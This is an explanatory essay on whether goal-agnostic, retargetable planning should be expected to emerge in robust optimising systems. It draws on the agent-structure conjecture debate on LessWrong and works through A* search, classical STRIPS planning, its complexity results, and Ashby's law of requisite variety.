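# Goal-agnostic search over world models: should general-purpose planning be expected to emerge?

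## The claim and the steps it depends on

General-purpose search, also called general-purpose planning, is a process that takes in any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for reaching it. A route finder does this for roads, since the same program returns a route between any two addresses the user enters. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, expect general-purpose search to appear without anyone building it in, wherever a system gets good enough at holding part of the world steady against interference. Thane Ruthenis stated a strong form of this claim on the forum LessWrong, in a comment on John Wentworth's post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (29 September 2022). A household thermostat can be used to introduce nearly all of the claim's terms.

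### A thermostat

A thermostat wired to a heater keeps a room near 20 degrees. Together they form an *optimising system*, which steers some part of the world towards a small set of outcomes. Here those outcomes are a narrow band of the temperatures the room could have. A system's *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, however the system computes it. A thermostat's policy is among the simplest possible. In the terms of *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a formal treatment of agents, each internal state of the thermostat leads to one of a few actions.

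A thermostat turns the heat on when the house is cold and off when it is warm. Each of these is a *stored response*, an action fixed in advance for a situation and carried out without using a model of the house. A slightly better thermostat might also have a rule to start heating an hour early on frosty mornings. That is a *heuristic*, a rule that picks an action or guides a search with little computation and is usually, but not always, right. This one wastes gas on frosty mornings when the family is away.

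A *world model* is an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Most thermostats keep rooms warm without one. A thermostat would have a world model if it held a simulation of how the house loses heat, took in the weather forecast, and could predict tonight's temperature under each heating schedule available to it.

The thermostat's rules came from a *selection process*, meaning whatever shapes an optimising system from outside. Here, a manufacturer tested designs and kept the ones that worked. For animals the selection process is evolution, and for a neural network it is training, which adjusts the network's numerical weights a little at a time to improve its score.

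The thermostat is also *embedded*, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on and so too small to model all of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theoretical problems that follow from this, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. She also lacks clean channels for input and output, can alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, but her smallness matters most for Ruthenis, who describes embeddedness as limited knowledge, processing capacity and memory.

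### The conjecture and the prize

Ruthenis was responding to an existing question in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are. *Agent structure problem*, a reference page, traces the question within that field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, who asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* repeats his version.

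Wentworth makes the more specific conjecture that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very likely contains a world model and a search process. "Very likely" means with probability approaching 1 as the system's size or the optimisation pressure behind it grows. A proof would be a *selection theorem*, which has the form "agents selected under criterion X have property Y".

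A few months before Wentworth's post, Thomas Kwa had offered 5,000 dollars to anyone who found a precise statement of the theorem and beat Wentworth to a full proof. A disproof would also win, provided it came with a proof of some well-motivated weaker statement, and partial contributions would earn a proportional share. The sum was to shrink to zero over roughly twelve months, as Wentworth completed the series of posts in which he was working towards the result. (Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) belongs to that series.)

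Most of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* warns entrants against solving the wrong problem. A qualifying theorem has to show something about what is inside the system. Showing that the system acts *as if* it had a model is not enough, because two thermostats could behave identically while one computes its plans and the other reads them from an enormous table. Wentworth therefore gives no credit to standard coherence theorems, which show that an agent with suitably consistent choices acts as if it were maximising some quantity, or to the Good Regulator theorem, an old result about controllers and models.

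He wants modules instead. The world model receives observations. The search process takes in a goal, queries the world model, and outputs a plan, and nothing else of consequence passes between it and the rest of the system. The boundary around each module only has to hold statistically. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in someone's brain crosses the boundary, but this is allowed because it carries no information.

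Wentworth also requires more of a disproof than of a proof. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, as long as it allows for hidden facts and an enormous number of possible states. A disproof must rule out every such framework. It cannot, for example, treat the system as an arbitrary computer program and cite Rice's theorem (no general procedure can decide what arbitrary programs do), because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. This rule is reasonable for a prize, but it makes the conjecture hard to disprove, so the lack of a disproof is weak evidence that the conjecture is true. Proving it has not been easy either. *Towards a formalization* describes a project that was too short to find and prove a theorem version.

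### What Ruthenis claimed

The comment offers two reasons, "off the top of my head", to expect the conjecture to hold. One concerns the world model, and the other is the claim itself. An embedded system that keeps facing new attacks needs an efficient way to generate counter-moves. According to Ruthenis, there seem to be general-purpose algorithms that extract solutions to new problems from a world model whatever the goal, and "under embeddedness/real-world conditions, optimizing systems are likely/required to converge to" them.

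Ruthenis added the condition that the system and its target must be exposed to the world. If both are hidden behind an event horizon, simple heuristics can deal with whatever outside influence remains. An ordinary thermostat is therefore not a counterexample. The relevant thermostat would hold a room at its set temperature while a hostile human civilisation tried to cool the room down. Ruthenis proposed adding the word "robustly" to the conjecture's premise to capture this condition, and Wentworth, who had intended it from the start, edited his post.

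Those who raised the question want to understand AI systems that choose actions for their consequences. One respondent to the LessWrong question *Why do we care about agency for alignment* wrote that such systems are the ones that will shape the future. The respondent added that real ones are finite and therefore share features, such as modularity and a world model, that make them easier to reason about. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth complained that biologists speak of goals and world models in the bacterium *E. coli* but have no method for recovering either from the cell's low-level dynamics. People who study trained neural networks would like such a method too. The claim concerns whether these networks contain a distinct planner, which takes a goal as input, for such a method to recover.

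### How strong, and about what

"Likely/required" combines two claims, and the second is much stronger. A single optimising system that withstands novel attacks without a general planner would refute the claim that convergence is required. The same system would only be an exception to the claim that convergence is likely. Testing that weaker claim means finding out how common such exceptions are, which requires specifying the population of systems to count.

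Calling one kind of system more likely than another has no definite meaning until someone says what process produces the systems. In an exchange under Wentworth's post that shows this difficulty, Alex Flint described a computer that holds an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system and a script that waits a day, then uses the flaw to take over machines across the internet. The computer has no world model and plans nothing. Eigil Rischel replied that the vast majority of a computer's possible starting states contain no such script, unless a programmer who does have a world model put it there. Flint answered that the vast majority of arrangements of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms do not contain that programmer either, and that the script is more likely to form by chance because it is far simpler than a human. Both have a point, but they cannot settle the disagreement without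 specifying a process, and evolution and training are the obvious candidates.

That raises a further ambiguity about what converges. The subject of Ruthenis's sentence is "optimizing systems", so it seems to describe a running system that meets one new attack after another, learns from them, and ends up planning. But the claim can also be about the selection process, in which case evolution or training, pushed hard enough, would settle on designs that have a planner in them from the start. Either can happen without the other. An animal might learn to plan within its lifetime, and a trained network might contain a planner that never changes after training.

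They differ most clearly in another of Flint's examples. A central computer sends out robots every day, each following a simple fixed policy for collecting some resource. Every night it picks the best collectors and builds more like them, so the fleet improves even though no robot plans anything. The computer could also train a predictor on the robots' video footage to estimate how a new policy would perform, and search for policies that score well. The selection process would then clearly contain a world model and a search, while the robots themselves might be as simple as before. The claim fits this whole arrangement but not any single robot. Adam Jermyn was similarly uneasy about natural selection, which he said "kind of has a world model" in the DNA of adapted organisms, but plans only in an extremely short-sighted way.

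Anyone applying the claim to a particular system therefore has to decide first what counts as part of that system, and keep to that decision if a counterexample turns up. The argument is easiest to test when the system is just the thing that acts, such as the robot rather than the factory.

### The five steps

Ruthenis's comment goes from robust steering to a general planner in a few lines. The full argument has five steps, and the claim depends on all of them.

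1. Distant control needs prediction. To hold a far-off outcome in place, Ruthenis argues, a system must control the causal path that leads to it and offset whatever the rest of the world does to it. Both require the system to predict effects and counter them in advance, and Ruthenis counts any internal process that manages this as a world model "by definition". *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* puts the intuition in terms of cause and effect: if an agent's actions go on controlling some quantity while the world around it changes, the agent must have learned how the causes of that quantity influence it. Theorems in this spirit now exist, among them those of Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, and of *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The weak spot is "in advance". An ordinary thermostat offsets disturbances too, but only once the room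 has cooled, and for that it needs no prediction at all. The step looks most secure where actions take a long time to have their effect, since a correction made afterwards then comes too late.

2. Novel attacks defeat stored responses. A stored response covers a situation that the selection process, or the designer, allowed for. The hostile civilisation may cut the gas main, bribe the electrician and then build a giant sunshade over the house, and no manufacturer put those in the table. With no entry to read off, the system has to work out an answer from what it does have, which is its world model. There is a gap here, because a heuristic can cover cases that nobody had in mind. "If the room cools while the heater is on, switch to the backup" deals with a cut gas main, a broken pump and a good many other attacks without identifying any of them.

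3. Limits on memory and computation favour one shared planner. A system with boundless memory could carry a separate solver for every problem it might meet. An embedded system cannot, and a single method that serves for all of them takes up space only once. But planning costs time, and embedded systems are short of that as well. Flint remarked that he could run a very general modelling and planning program on his own computer, connect it to real sensors and motors, and see it do nothing interesting, because it would be too slow. He also sketched a program with no tidy modules. It keeps one plan, repeatedly draws a batch of candidate world models, scores each against the evidence, and nudges the plan in the direction that each model favours, with the better-scoring models counting for more. No settled picture of the world sits anywhere in its memory, yet Flint expects it to arrive eventually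 at the same plan as a neatly divided system. It would generally need more computation to get there, and he thought the interesting result would be a proof that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning apart. If he is right, good behaviour alone cannot establish the structure Wentworth is looking for, and the case has to rest on cost.

4. Selection processes can find that planner. A design may be the best available and still be out of reach. Evolution and training both proceed largely by small changes, and half a planner could easily do worse than a good set of heuristics. On this the comment is thin: Ruthenis says that suitable algorithms seem to exist and that systems converge on them, and gives no route. Flint suspected that an explicit world model with an explicit search over it is simply the architecture human engineers have settled on, one way among others of organising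 information in order to act.

5. The planner works for any goal. Suppose the besieged thermostat does plan. Perhaps someone could replace "20 degrees" with "keep the cellar dry" and get an equally competent plan back. Such a planner is *goal-agnostic*, meaning that it works the same way whichever goal it receives, and the system is *retargetable* if changing the goal input alone is enough to point it at the new goal. Or perhaps the planning is so bound up with temperature that there is nowhere to put a different goal. A system selected for a single outcome never has to show which of these it is. The best reason to expect the general kind is that one fixed goal breaks up into many smaller ones (find fuel, mend the pump, mislead the besiegers), and each of those is a planning problem in its own right. All of them still serve the temperature of one room, however, and a planner that copes with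 every one of them might yet have no use for the cellar.

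## What counts as general-purpose search

Wentworth defines general-purpose search only by its input, a goal, and its output, a plan. He wrote the definition after finding that people who doubted his ideas about search had one method in mind, known on the forum as "babble and prune", which generates candidate plans, throws out the bad ones and repeats. The sceptics reasoned that such a wasteful method would probably not emerge from training. Wentworth agreed that it was wasteful but objected that most good search does not work that way.

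His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. The town has a dozen stores, so the choice of store can wait. Free time is scarce, so the person looks at the calendar first, finds a gap, and then picks a store near where they will be. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a gap late in the day. Each of these thoughts rules out a large group of trips at once, and the person never compares two complete trips.

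Evaluating consequences still matters, but as a check on how well the finished plan meets the goal specification. The definition covers only planning. A general problem solver also needs the separate abilities to gather information, update the world model, carry out the plan and notice when it has gone wrong.

The definition, read literally, also includes a table that lists a plan for every goal. Such a table would be enormous for a wide class of goals but is practical for a small one. Ruthenis's claim is about algorithms that extract solutions from a world model, so judging it requires the further condition that a change in the world model changes the plan.

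Alex Turner, commenting under the post, asked why Wentworth did not call the process general-purpose planning, since "search" suggests specific algorithms that work through a tree of possibilities. He then noticed that "planning" also has unwanted associations, from the field of AI planning. Wentworth replied that he wanted readers to think of those algorithms, because they do not babble and prune either. Turner said he was now confused about what the post was arguing. Either word works for the definition, but Turner's worry matters in practice, because someone who takes "search" to mean a list of complete candidate plans may look for such a list inside a neural network, fail to find it, and wrongly conclude that the network does not plan.

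### A* in a 5 by 5 maze

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard route-finding algorithm and one of those Wentworth had in mind. It is small enough to run by hand in this maze:

```
      a   b   c   d   e
  1   .   .   .   .   .
  2   .   #   #   #   X
  3   S   .   .   #   .
  4   .   #   #   #   .
  5   .   .   Y   .   .
```

The walker starts at S (cell a3) and moves one cell at a time up, right, down or left. Cells marked # are walls. X (cell e2) and Y (cell c5) are different goals. The open cells form a ring with a short dead end leading off it, from a3 through b3 to c3.

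A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from, with two numbers for each cell. The first, *g*, is the number of steps taken to reach the cell from S. The second, *h*, estimates the number of steps left by adding the rows and columns between the cell and the goal, as if the maze had no walls. Their sum, *f* = *g* + *h*, estimates the length of a complete route through that cell.

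At each turn the algorithm takes the cell with the lowest *f* off the list. If that cell is the goal, it stops. Otherwise it expands the cell, which means adding the cell's open neighbours to the list with their own numbers. When two cells tie on *f*, the one with the smaller *h* goes first, and if they still tie, the one that joined the list earlier. Neighbours join in the order up, right, down, left. (In mazes with more loops, A* also has to correct *g* when it finds a shorter way to a cell, but that never happens here.)

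With X as the goal, the run goes as follows.

| Turn | Cell | *g* | *h* | *f* | Joins the list (with its *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | a2 (5), b3 (5), a4 (7) |
| 2 | a2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | a1 (7) |
| 3 | b3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | c3 (5) |
| 4 | c3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | none |
| 5 | a1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | b1 (7) |
| 6 | b1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | c1 (7) |
| 7 | c1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | d1 (7) |
| 8 | d1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | e1 (7) |
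| 9 | e1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | e2 (7) |
| 10 | e2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | goal reached |

On turns 3 and 4 the search goes into the dead end, because c3 is only three cells from X if one ignores the walls. Nothing new joins the list there, so the search falls back on a1 and follows the top corridor to X, a route of seven steps. Cell a4, the entrance to the bottom corridor, is still on the list at the end with an *f* of 7. Since *h* never overestimates, no route through a4 can be shorter than seven steps, and the algorithm can stop without looking. (The bottom route in fact takes nine.)

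For the second run, only the goal cell changes, from e2 to c5.

| Turn | Cell | *g* | *h* | *f* | Joins the list (with its *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | a2 (6), b3 (4), a4 (4) |
| 2 | b3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | c3 (4) |
| 3 | c3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | none |
| 4 | a4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | a5 (4) |
| 5 | a5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | b5 (4) |
| 6 | b5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | c5 (4) |
| 7 | c5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | goal reached |

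The walker now goes down and round the bottom in four steps. The code, the map and the rule for computing *h* have not changed, so the search is retargetable in the strict sense. It also meets the added condition about the world model. If someone builds a wall at c1 and the map records it, the same code returns the nine-step bottom route to X, whereas a stored list of moves would send the walker into the wall.

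Babble and prune would do far worse, because only one of the 4⁷ (16,384) sequences of seven moves ends at X. A* finds that sequence after taking ten cells off its list.

### Relaxation, subproblems and caching

The estimate *h* accounts for part of that difference. If *h* is zero everywhere, the same algorithm takes sixteen cells off the list to reach X instead of ten, and eleven to reach Y instead of seven. The saving hardly matters in a maze this small, but on a large map it can determine whether the search finishes.

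*h* is the exact solution to an easier problem, the same maze without walls, so nobody has to invent it specially for this maze. *Problem relaxation* means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving what remains, and using the answer to guide the search on the full problem. Removing walls can only add routes, so the shortest route in the easier maze is never longer than the shortest route in the real one, and *h* therefore never overestimates. Wentworth calls relaxation a generator of heuristics, and it is his main evidence that a planner can be both general and fast. New kinds of problems need new heuristics, but the same method can produce them. He adds that many heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal, as the distance rule does here.

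A search program can also call itself to solve subproblems. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder can first look for routes to Sacramento or San Francisco, which the same program can find. A* similarly builds its answer from smaller ones, since each *g* in the tables is the length of the shortest route from S to that cell. This recursion is why Wentworth expects retargetable search even in a system with a single fixed goal.

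Caching means storing the solutions to subproblems that come up often. After the first run, the system could store the six-step route from S to the corner e1, and a later request for X would need only one more step. But a planner that always reused the route through e1 would take nine steps to reach e4, which is seven steps away round the bottom. Wentworth does not count stored solutions as heuristics, because they mostly speed up the search without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq disagreed in the comments, arguing that relaxation and caching both swap a hard problem for a related one that is easy, either because it has fewer constraints or because its answer is already known.

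Leon Lang objected that none of this removes trial and error. When a shopper asks a computer which stores are open, the computer still has to test each entry in a database. Chess players, too, sometimes propose moves and examine the best of them, and Lang recalled the champion Magnus Carlsen saying that he searches some positions almost exhaustively. Wentworth replied that trial and error becomes hopeless as the number of dimensions grows, or more precisely as solutions become rarer among the possibilities. It is fine once a large problem has been broken into several small ones, and most of the work is in breaking the problem up.

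The maze supports both of them. A* does try things, and it wasted two turns in the dead end, but it tries single steps, at most three new ones at a time, and never whole routes. Lang also objected that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, because someone has to know which constraints to drop. Wentworth's reply did not address this. Removing the walls gives a useful estimate, but removing the rule that the walker moves one cell at a time would put every goal one jump away and make the estimate useless.

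### Planners built by hand

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on a general planner in 1957. Their first programs had each handled one task, such as proving theorems in logic, and they wanted a single program that could model human problem solving across many tasks. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the result, the General Problem Solver (GPS). *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Newell called it the first program with pretensions to generality, because it kept its problem-solving machinery separate from the task description.

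GPS worked by *means-ends analysis*. It listed the differences between the current state and the goal, then chose the action that would best reduce the most important one. If that action was not yet possible, GPS treated making it possible as a new problem and worked on it in the same way. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, which a flight reduces best. The traveller first has to get to the airport and buy a ticket, so these become subproblems. Wentworth describes the same recursion more than sixty years later.

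The method worked on a variety of problems but did badly on larger ones. Laird and Rosenbloom report that GPS's subroutines had no information about the wider problem and would dig into "a deeper and deeper hole". The difference between the current state and the goal shows what is wrong with the current state but not how many steps remain, so GPS had no good way to judge which of two unfinished plans was closer to success. With ten plausible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences.

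Goals that interfere with each other were also a problem. Suppose three blocks are on a table, with C on A and B standing alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A solver that handles one part of the goal at a time has to undo the first part to achieve the second, whichever it starts with. If it starts with A on B, it has to take A off again to move B. If it starts with B on C, A is stuck under both blocks until it takes B off again.

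Newell and Simon saw that people in the middle of a logic problem would ignore most of the details, sketch a short plan and then fill it in, which GPS could not do. An extended version, Planning GPS, first solved an abstract version of the problem and used that solution as a guide, but it never moved between the two levels as easily as people did. In every version, a programmer had to formulate the problem by deciding which actions and facts mattered, so part of the intelligence in a GPS solution was the programmer's. Newell spent much of his later career on the limitations that kept these early models from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024).

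The best-known descendant of GPS was a planner called STRIPS, whose language for describing problems became a standard. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives a simplified version in which a problem consists of conditions that can be true or false, operators (the available actions), an initial state, and goals. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold for it to have any effect, and postconditions, which are the conditions it makes true or false. For example, moving C from A to the table requires that C be clear and on A. Afterwards C is on the table, A is clear, and C is no longer on A. The three-block puzzle takes 12 conditions and 18 operators.

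A *domain-independent planner* accepts any problem in such a language. The planner can edit the description because it is explicit, which answers part of Lang's complaint about relaxation. In *delete relaxation*, the planner removes every postcondition that makes something false. Whatever becomes true then stays true, so no action can undo another. For example, C can be on the table and still on A.

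The three-block puzzle has three possible first moves. For each move, the table gives the length of the shortest relaxed plan after it and the true number of moves still needed.

| First move | Relaxed estimate | True number of moves left |
|---|---|---|
| C onto the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 3 | 4 |

The estimate leads the planner to the right first move, although nobody gave it any information about towers. The estimate is too low for the last move because in the relaxed puzzle B stays on C even after the planner has lifted it off. A programmer supplied GPS's knowledge of the task, whereas this planner derives its guidance from the same description that defines the problem.

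Delete relaxation remains a standard topic. Helmert and Röger (2025) list it in their university lecture slides, *Computational Complexity of Planning*, among the main approaches, along with abstraction, which treats many states as one, and constraint-based methods. Bylander showed that if every precondition and postcondition is positive, checking whether a plan exists takes only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the *shortest* plan is still NP-complete, so no fast general method for it is known. This helps to explain why many planners settle for a rough estimate of the relaxed plan's length. If the estimate is too high, A* may return a route that is not the shortest.

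### How hard planning can get

A maze can be described by listing its cells one by one. Most planning problems come in a more compact description, and a short description can stand for a huge number of states. Adding 30 doors to the 5 by 5 maze, each either open or shut, lengthens the description by a page or so but increases the number of states from 18 to about 19 billion. According to Helmert (2009), in *Computational complexity of classical planning*, the difficulty is that known methods run in time polynomial in the number of states, but not in the length of the description.

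Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists in this language is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Computer scientists generally believe that they are harder than NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that a modest amount of memory is enough. With *n* conditions there are at most 2ⁿ states, and a plan never needs to visit a state twice, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To find out whether a plan of length *N* leads from one state to another, the computer tries every possible halfway state and checks each half of the plan in the same way, with length *N*/2. The halving stops after about log₂ *N* levels, which is at most *n*. The computer has to remember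 only one halfway state per level, although the search takes an astronomical amount of time.

Second, planning can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander shows how to translate any Turing machine computation that uses polynomial memory into a planning problem. The conditions record the tape's contents and the head's position, each step of the program becomes a few operators, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A fast planner could therefore solve any problem in PSPACE quickly.

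A row of *n* switches illustrates the hard cases. Suppose a switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns those switches off. The switches then count upwards in binary, so getting from all off to all on takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 switches. No shorter plan exists, so when *n* is large, even writing the plan out takes too long.

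Limiting each operator to two preconditions and two postconditions still leaves the problem PSPACE-complete. For operators with one of each, the exact complexity is still unknown, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). Bylander found a few easy classes, but they are narrow and appear to need quite different algorithms. Only one, in which operators have no preconditions, looked easy for means-ends analysis.

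These results assume that the planner knows the whole state and that every action has a single certain effect, but neither is true for an embedded system. Helmert and Röger report that if actions have uncertain outcomes and the planner sees only part of the state, the problem becomes complete for doubly exponential time, a far harder class. If the problem description includes numerical quantities, most versions are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

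Bylander's results do not favour heuristics over planning, although they may at first seem to count against Ruthenis. Bylander points out that they hold whether a planner deliberates, reacts or works from past cases. The same limit applies to any compact set of quick rules that would lead to the goal whenever it was reachable. If these problems are as hard as they seem, every fast method of modest size must fail on some of them, so it is more useful to compare which problems each method fails on.

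The *no-free-lunch theorems* look like a more direct threat. If each plan in a finite set has a score, any two search methods that never try the same plan twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning the scores. This is because, in that average, the scores a method has already found carry no information about the rest, so it makes no difference which plan it tries next. The same holds for any collection of score assignments that stays the same when the scores are shuffled among the plans.

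Real problems have structure that almost all of the possible score assignments lack. In a maze, two routes that differ by one step usually end in neighbouring cells, whereas in almost all of the assignments their scores are unrelated. The theorems also assume that a searcher has no information about a candidate until it has tried it, but A* has the map and can calculate a bound on routes it has never explored. The theorems are still a reason to be careful with the word "general", because a planner that beats blind guessing does so by using some structure in its problems, and it loses the advantage where that structure is missing.

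### How much generality is left

Wentworth's definition allows for all this, since it explicitly doesn't require a general-purpose search to solve every problem, or even every problem with a short description. The search only has to handle a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment. Bylander, however, called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". He guessed that the study of general planning would turn into the study of many special problems, each encoded in a general planner much as programmers write different algorithms in one programming language. He also mentioned work suggesting that most problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise, so the worst case may be rare in practice.

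"General" can mean covering many goals in one world or covering many worlds. In the translation Bylander's proof uses, the goal is always the same condition, that the machine accepts, so all the difficulty comes from the operators and the initial state. The proof is therefore evidence against a planner that works in every possible world, but much weaker evidence against one that handles many goals in the one world a given system inhabits. That world may also contain hard problems.

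Oliver Sourbut argued that the definition is too wide in another way, because it includes a formula from linear algebra. Suppose a building has three heaters and five rooms, and a matrix *M* records how much each heater warms each room. For any list *t* of temperature rises that the residents want, the heater settings *x* = (*MᵀM*)⁻¹*Mᵀt* minimize the sum of the squared errors, provided that no heater's effect is a combination of the others'. The formula turns any goal *t* into a plan without considering alternatives. Sourbut calls this kind of matrix inversion a powerful heuristic, and reserves "search" for processes that weigh proposals, even if they weigh only one, as long as they could have rejected it. On his account, the formula alone does not search, but a person who thinks of it, judges that it will work and applies it does.

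Wentworth did not reply to Sourbut in the thread. Sourbut noted one possible answer, that the formula's range of problems is not broad enough. That seems right for testing Ruthenis's claim. The formula still works when a heater breaks if someone corrects *M*. But if the heaters can only be fully on or fully off, an answer of 0.4 is not a usable plan, and the number of combinations to consider doubles with every heater. Sourbut's requirement that a system compare proposals is also a clear criterion, but it would exclude a system that solved a vast range of problems by some direct method not yet discovered, and such a system would surely support Ruthenis's claim.

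Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, suggested judging generality by whether a system can produce new heuristics for a new task, instead of reusing the few it already has. The heating formula fails that test, and so does A* if someone has to supply the distance rule. A planner passes if it gets its own estimate by editing each new problem description, at least for problems that someone has already written in the planner's language.

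## Do novel attacks call for planning?

The second step is that stored responses fail against novel attacks. Ruthenis gave the reasoning for this in a comment on Wentworth's post about general-purpose search. Agents often face circumstances they have never met, so they cannot have memorised a correct response, or even a nearly correct one. If failure is fatal, the surviving agents will tend to have some more general way of solving problems. Ruthenis called this a "direct pressure" towards generality, and Wentworth replied that it was an important point he had missed.

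According to Ruthenis, machine learning already has a mild version of this pressure, because developers train networks on new examples instead of repeating old ones. The pressure is much stronger when agents have to thrive in environments that are new to them, and Ruthenis suspects that human intelligence arose this way.

The argument shows that memorising situations is not enough, but it does not show that the system has to plan, since a simple heuristic may also cover the new case. Fatal failure also matters less to a population than to an individual. An animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it, so it would have gained a lot by working out the answer beforehand. But when a new antibiotic kills all but a few of a million bacteria, the survivors' descendants can resist it without any bacterium having planned.

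### Robust against what?

The claim covers only systems that steer robustly, like the thermostat that keeps a room warm while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it. Ruthenis described robust steering both as steering against powerful opposing influences and as having "the potential to arrive at strategies" against arbitrarily complex ones. These descriptions are not equivalent. Evolution and training reward success against the attacks that actually occur, so a system could have an excellent record against strong attacks but no potential to arrive at strategies against others.

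No system can withstand every attack. A determined civilisation could freeze the room even if a team of human engineers were defending it. The conjecture would therefore apply to nothing if its premise required success against all possible attacks. If the premise covered only a short list, a table of responses would be enough. Any useful version has to specify a range of attacks and how often the system must beat them. Wentworth allows a proposed solution to add conditions such as robustness, but he wants the judge to consider whether they restrict the claim too much.

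Ruthenis's exception for shielded systems is also a matter of degree. An event horizon is the extreme case, but a room deep in a cave stays at nearly the same temperature all year with no controller. Tortoises evolved shells, which work against predators they have never met. So a selection process can respond to attacks by improving the shield, and the better the shield gets, the less planning helps.

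### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), presented his *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law describes how many different responses a controller needs. Suppose a room would normally be at 20 degrees, but an attacker can cool it by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 8. The controller sees the attack, then sets a heater to add 0, 3 or 6 degrees.

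| Attack cools the room by | Heater adds | Resulting temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 20, 19 or 18 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | 20, 19 or 18 |
| 6, 7 or 8 | 6 | 20, 19 or 18 |

The room ends up at one of three temperatures, and no choice of settings can reduce that number. Under any one setting, different attacks produce different temperatures, so each setting can bring the room to exactly 20 degrees against at most one attack. Three settings can therefore do this against only three of the nine attacks, and the same limit applies to any other temperature. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* different outcomes. To hold the room at exactly 20 degrees against all nine attacks, the heater needs nine settings.

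Under the law, a system that faces more kinds of attack needs more kinds of response. This seems to support Ruthenis, but the law covers only the number of responses, not how the controller chooses among them. With nine settings, a table of nine rows would hold the room at 20 degrees, and so would the rule "add as much heat as the attack removes". The rule has no world model and would work just as well for nine hundred settings. The law also assumes that different attacks have different effects under the same response. A perfect wall violates that assumption because every attack on it has the same harmless outcome.

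A system can also have a large repertoire without storing any of its responses. For example, one that can flip ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible responses, one for each combination. But finding the right combination for a new attack is difficult.

Suppose only one combination of switches keeps the room warm, and all the others leave it equally cold. Trying combinations in random order takes about 513 attempts on average. If instead each correctly set switch makes the room a little warmer, regardless of the others, the system can flip the switches one at a time, undo any flip that cools the room, and find the answer after ten trial flips. Neither procedure uses a world model. Planning would be worth having in the first situation, especially if the room will freeze long before the 513th attempt.

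### The bomb, the virus and the script

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Flint asked whether a single system that steered distant things without a world model or planning would disprove the conjecture. Wentworth said it could in principle, but he would not be surprised if such a system showed only that the problem description lacked some condition and the claim was still basically right. Flint then offered four cases, but said they did not really rule the conjecture out.

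One was a nuclear bomb, which very reliably turns distant objects into scattered debris. Flint doubted that this was a small set of outcomes, and Rischel pointed out that debris is high-entropy because it can be arranged in so many ways. Jermyn objected that the bomb succeeds by brute force, since almost nothing withstands that much energy. He suggested requiring the actions to be specific to the starting situation. That would exclude the bomb, which does the same thing everywhere, but it would also exclude the cave and the tortoise's shell, which do hold things within narrow limits. These are excluded because they don't interest someone looking for agents, and their exclusion is no evidence that the remaining systems plan.

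Flint's second case was a pathogen that spreads through a large population and steers everyone towards coughing. Most pathogens were not built by a planner, so the case can't be dismissed as a planner's work. Jermyn answered that a pathogen that does not evolve will fail, because immune systems adapt to it and humans invent vaccines, while one that evolves is a case of natural selection. He gave a similar answer to the prewritten computer attack, which works only until someone patches the flaw. A system with a world model and the ability to plan could look for another flaw.

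The remaining case was a species that spreads out from one place and changes the environments it colonises. Flint suggested treating the generations that natural selection shaped beforehand as the controller, and the individual animals as its "messages or missiles". Jermyn hesitated over this case because of the information in DNA, but natural selection cannot predict a mutation's effects before they occur in a living animal. By the definition used here, it therefore has no world model, even though it can produce responses to new attacks. It is a weaker counterexample than it looks because it does not maintain any particular outcome. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and many ancestors of the surviving species looked and behaved quite differently.

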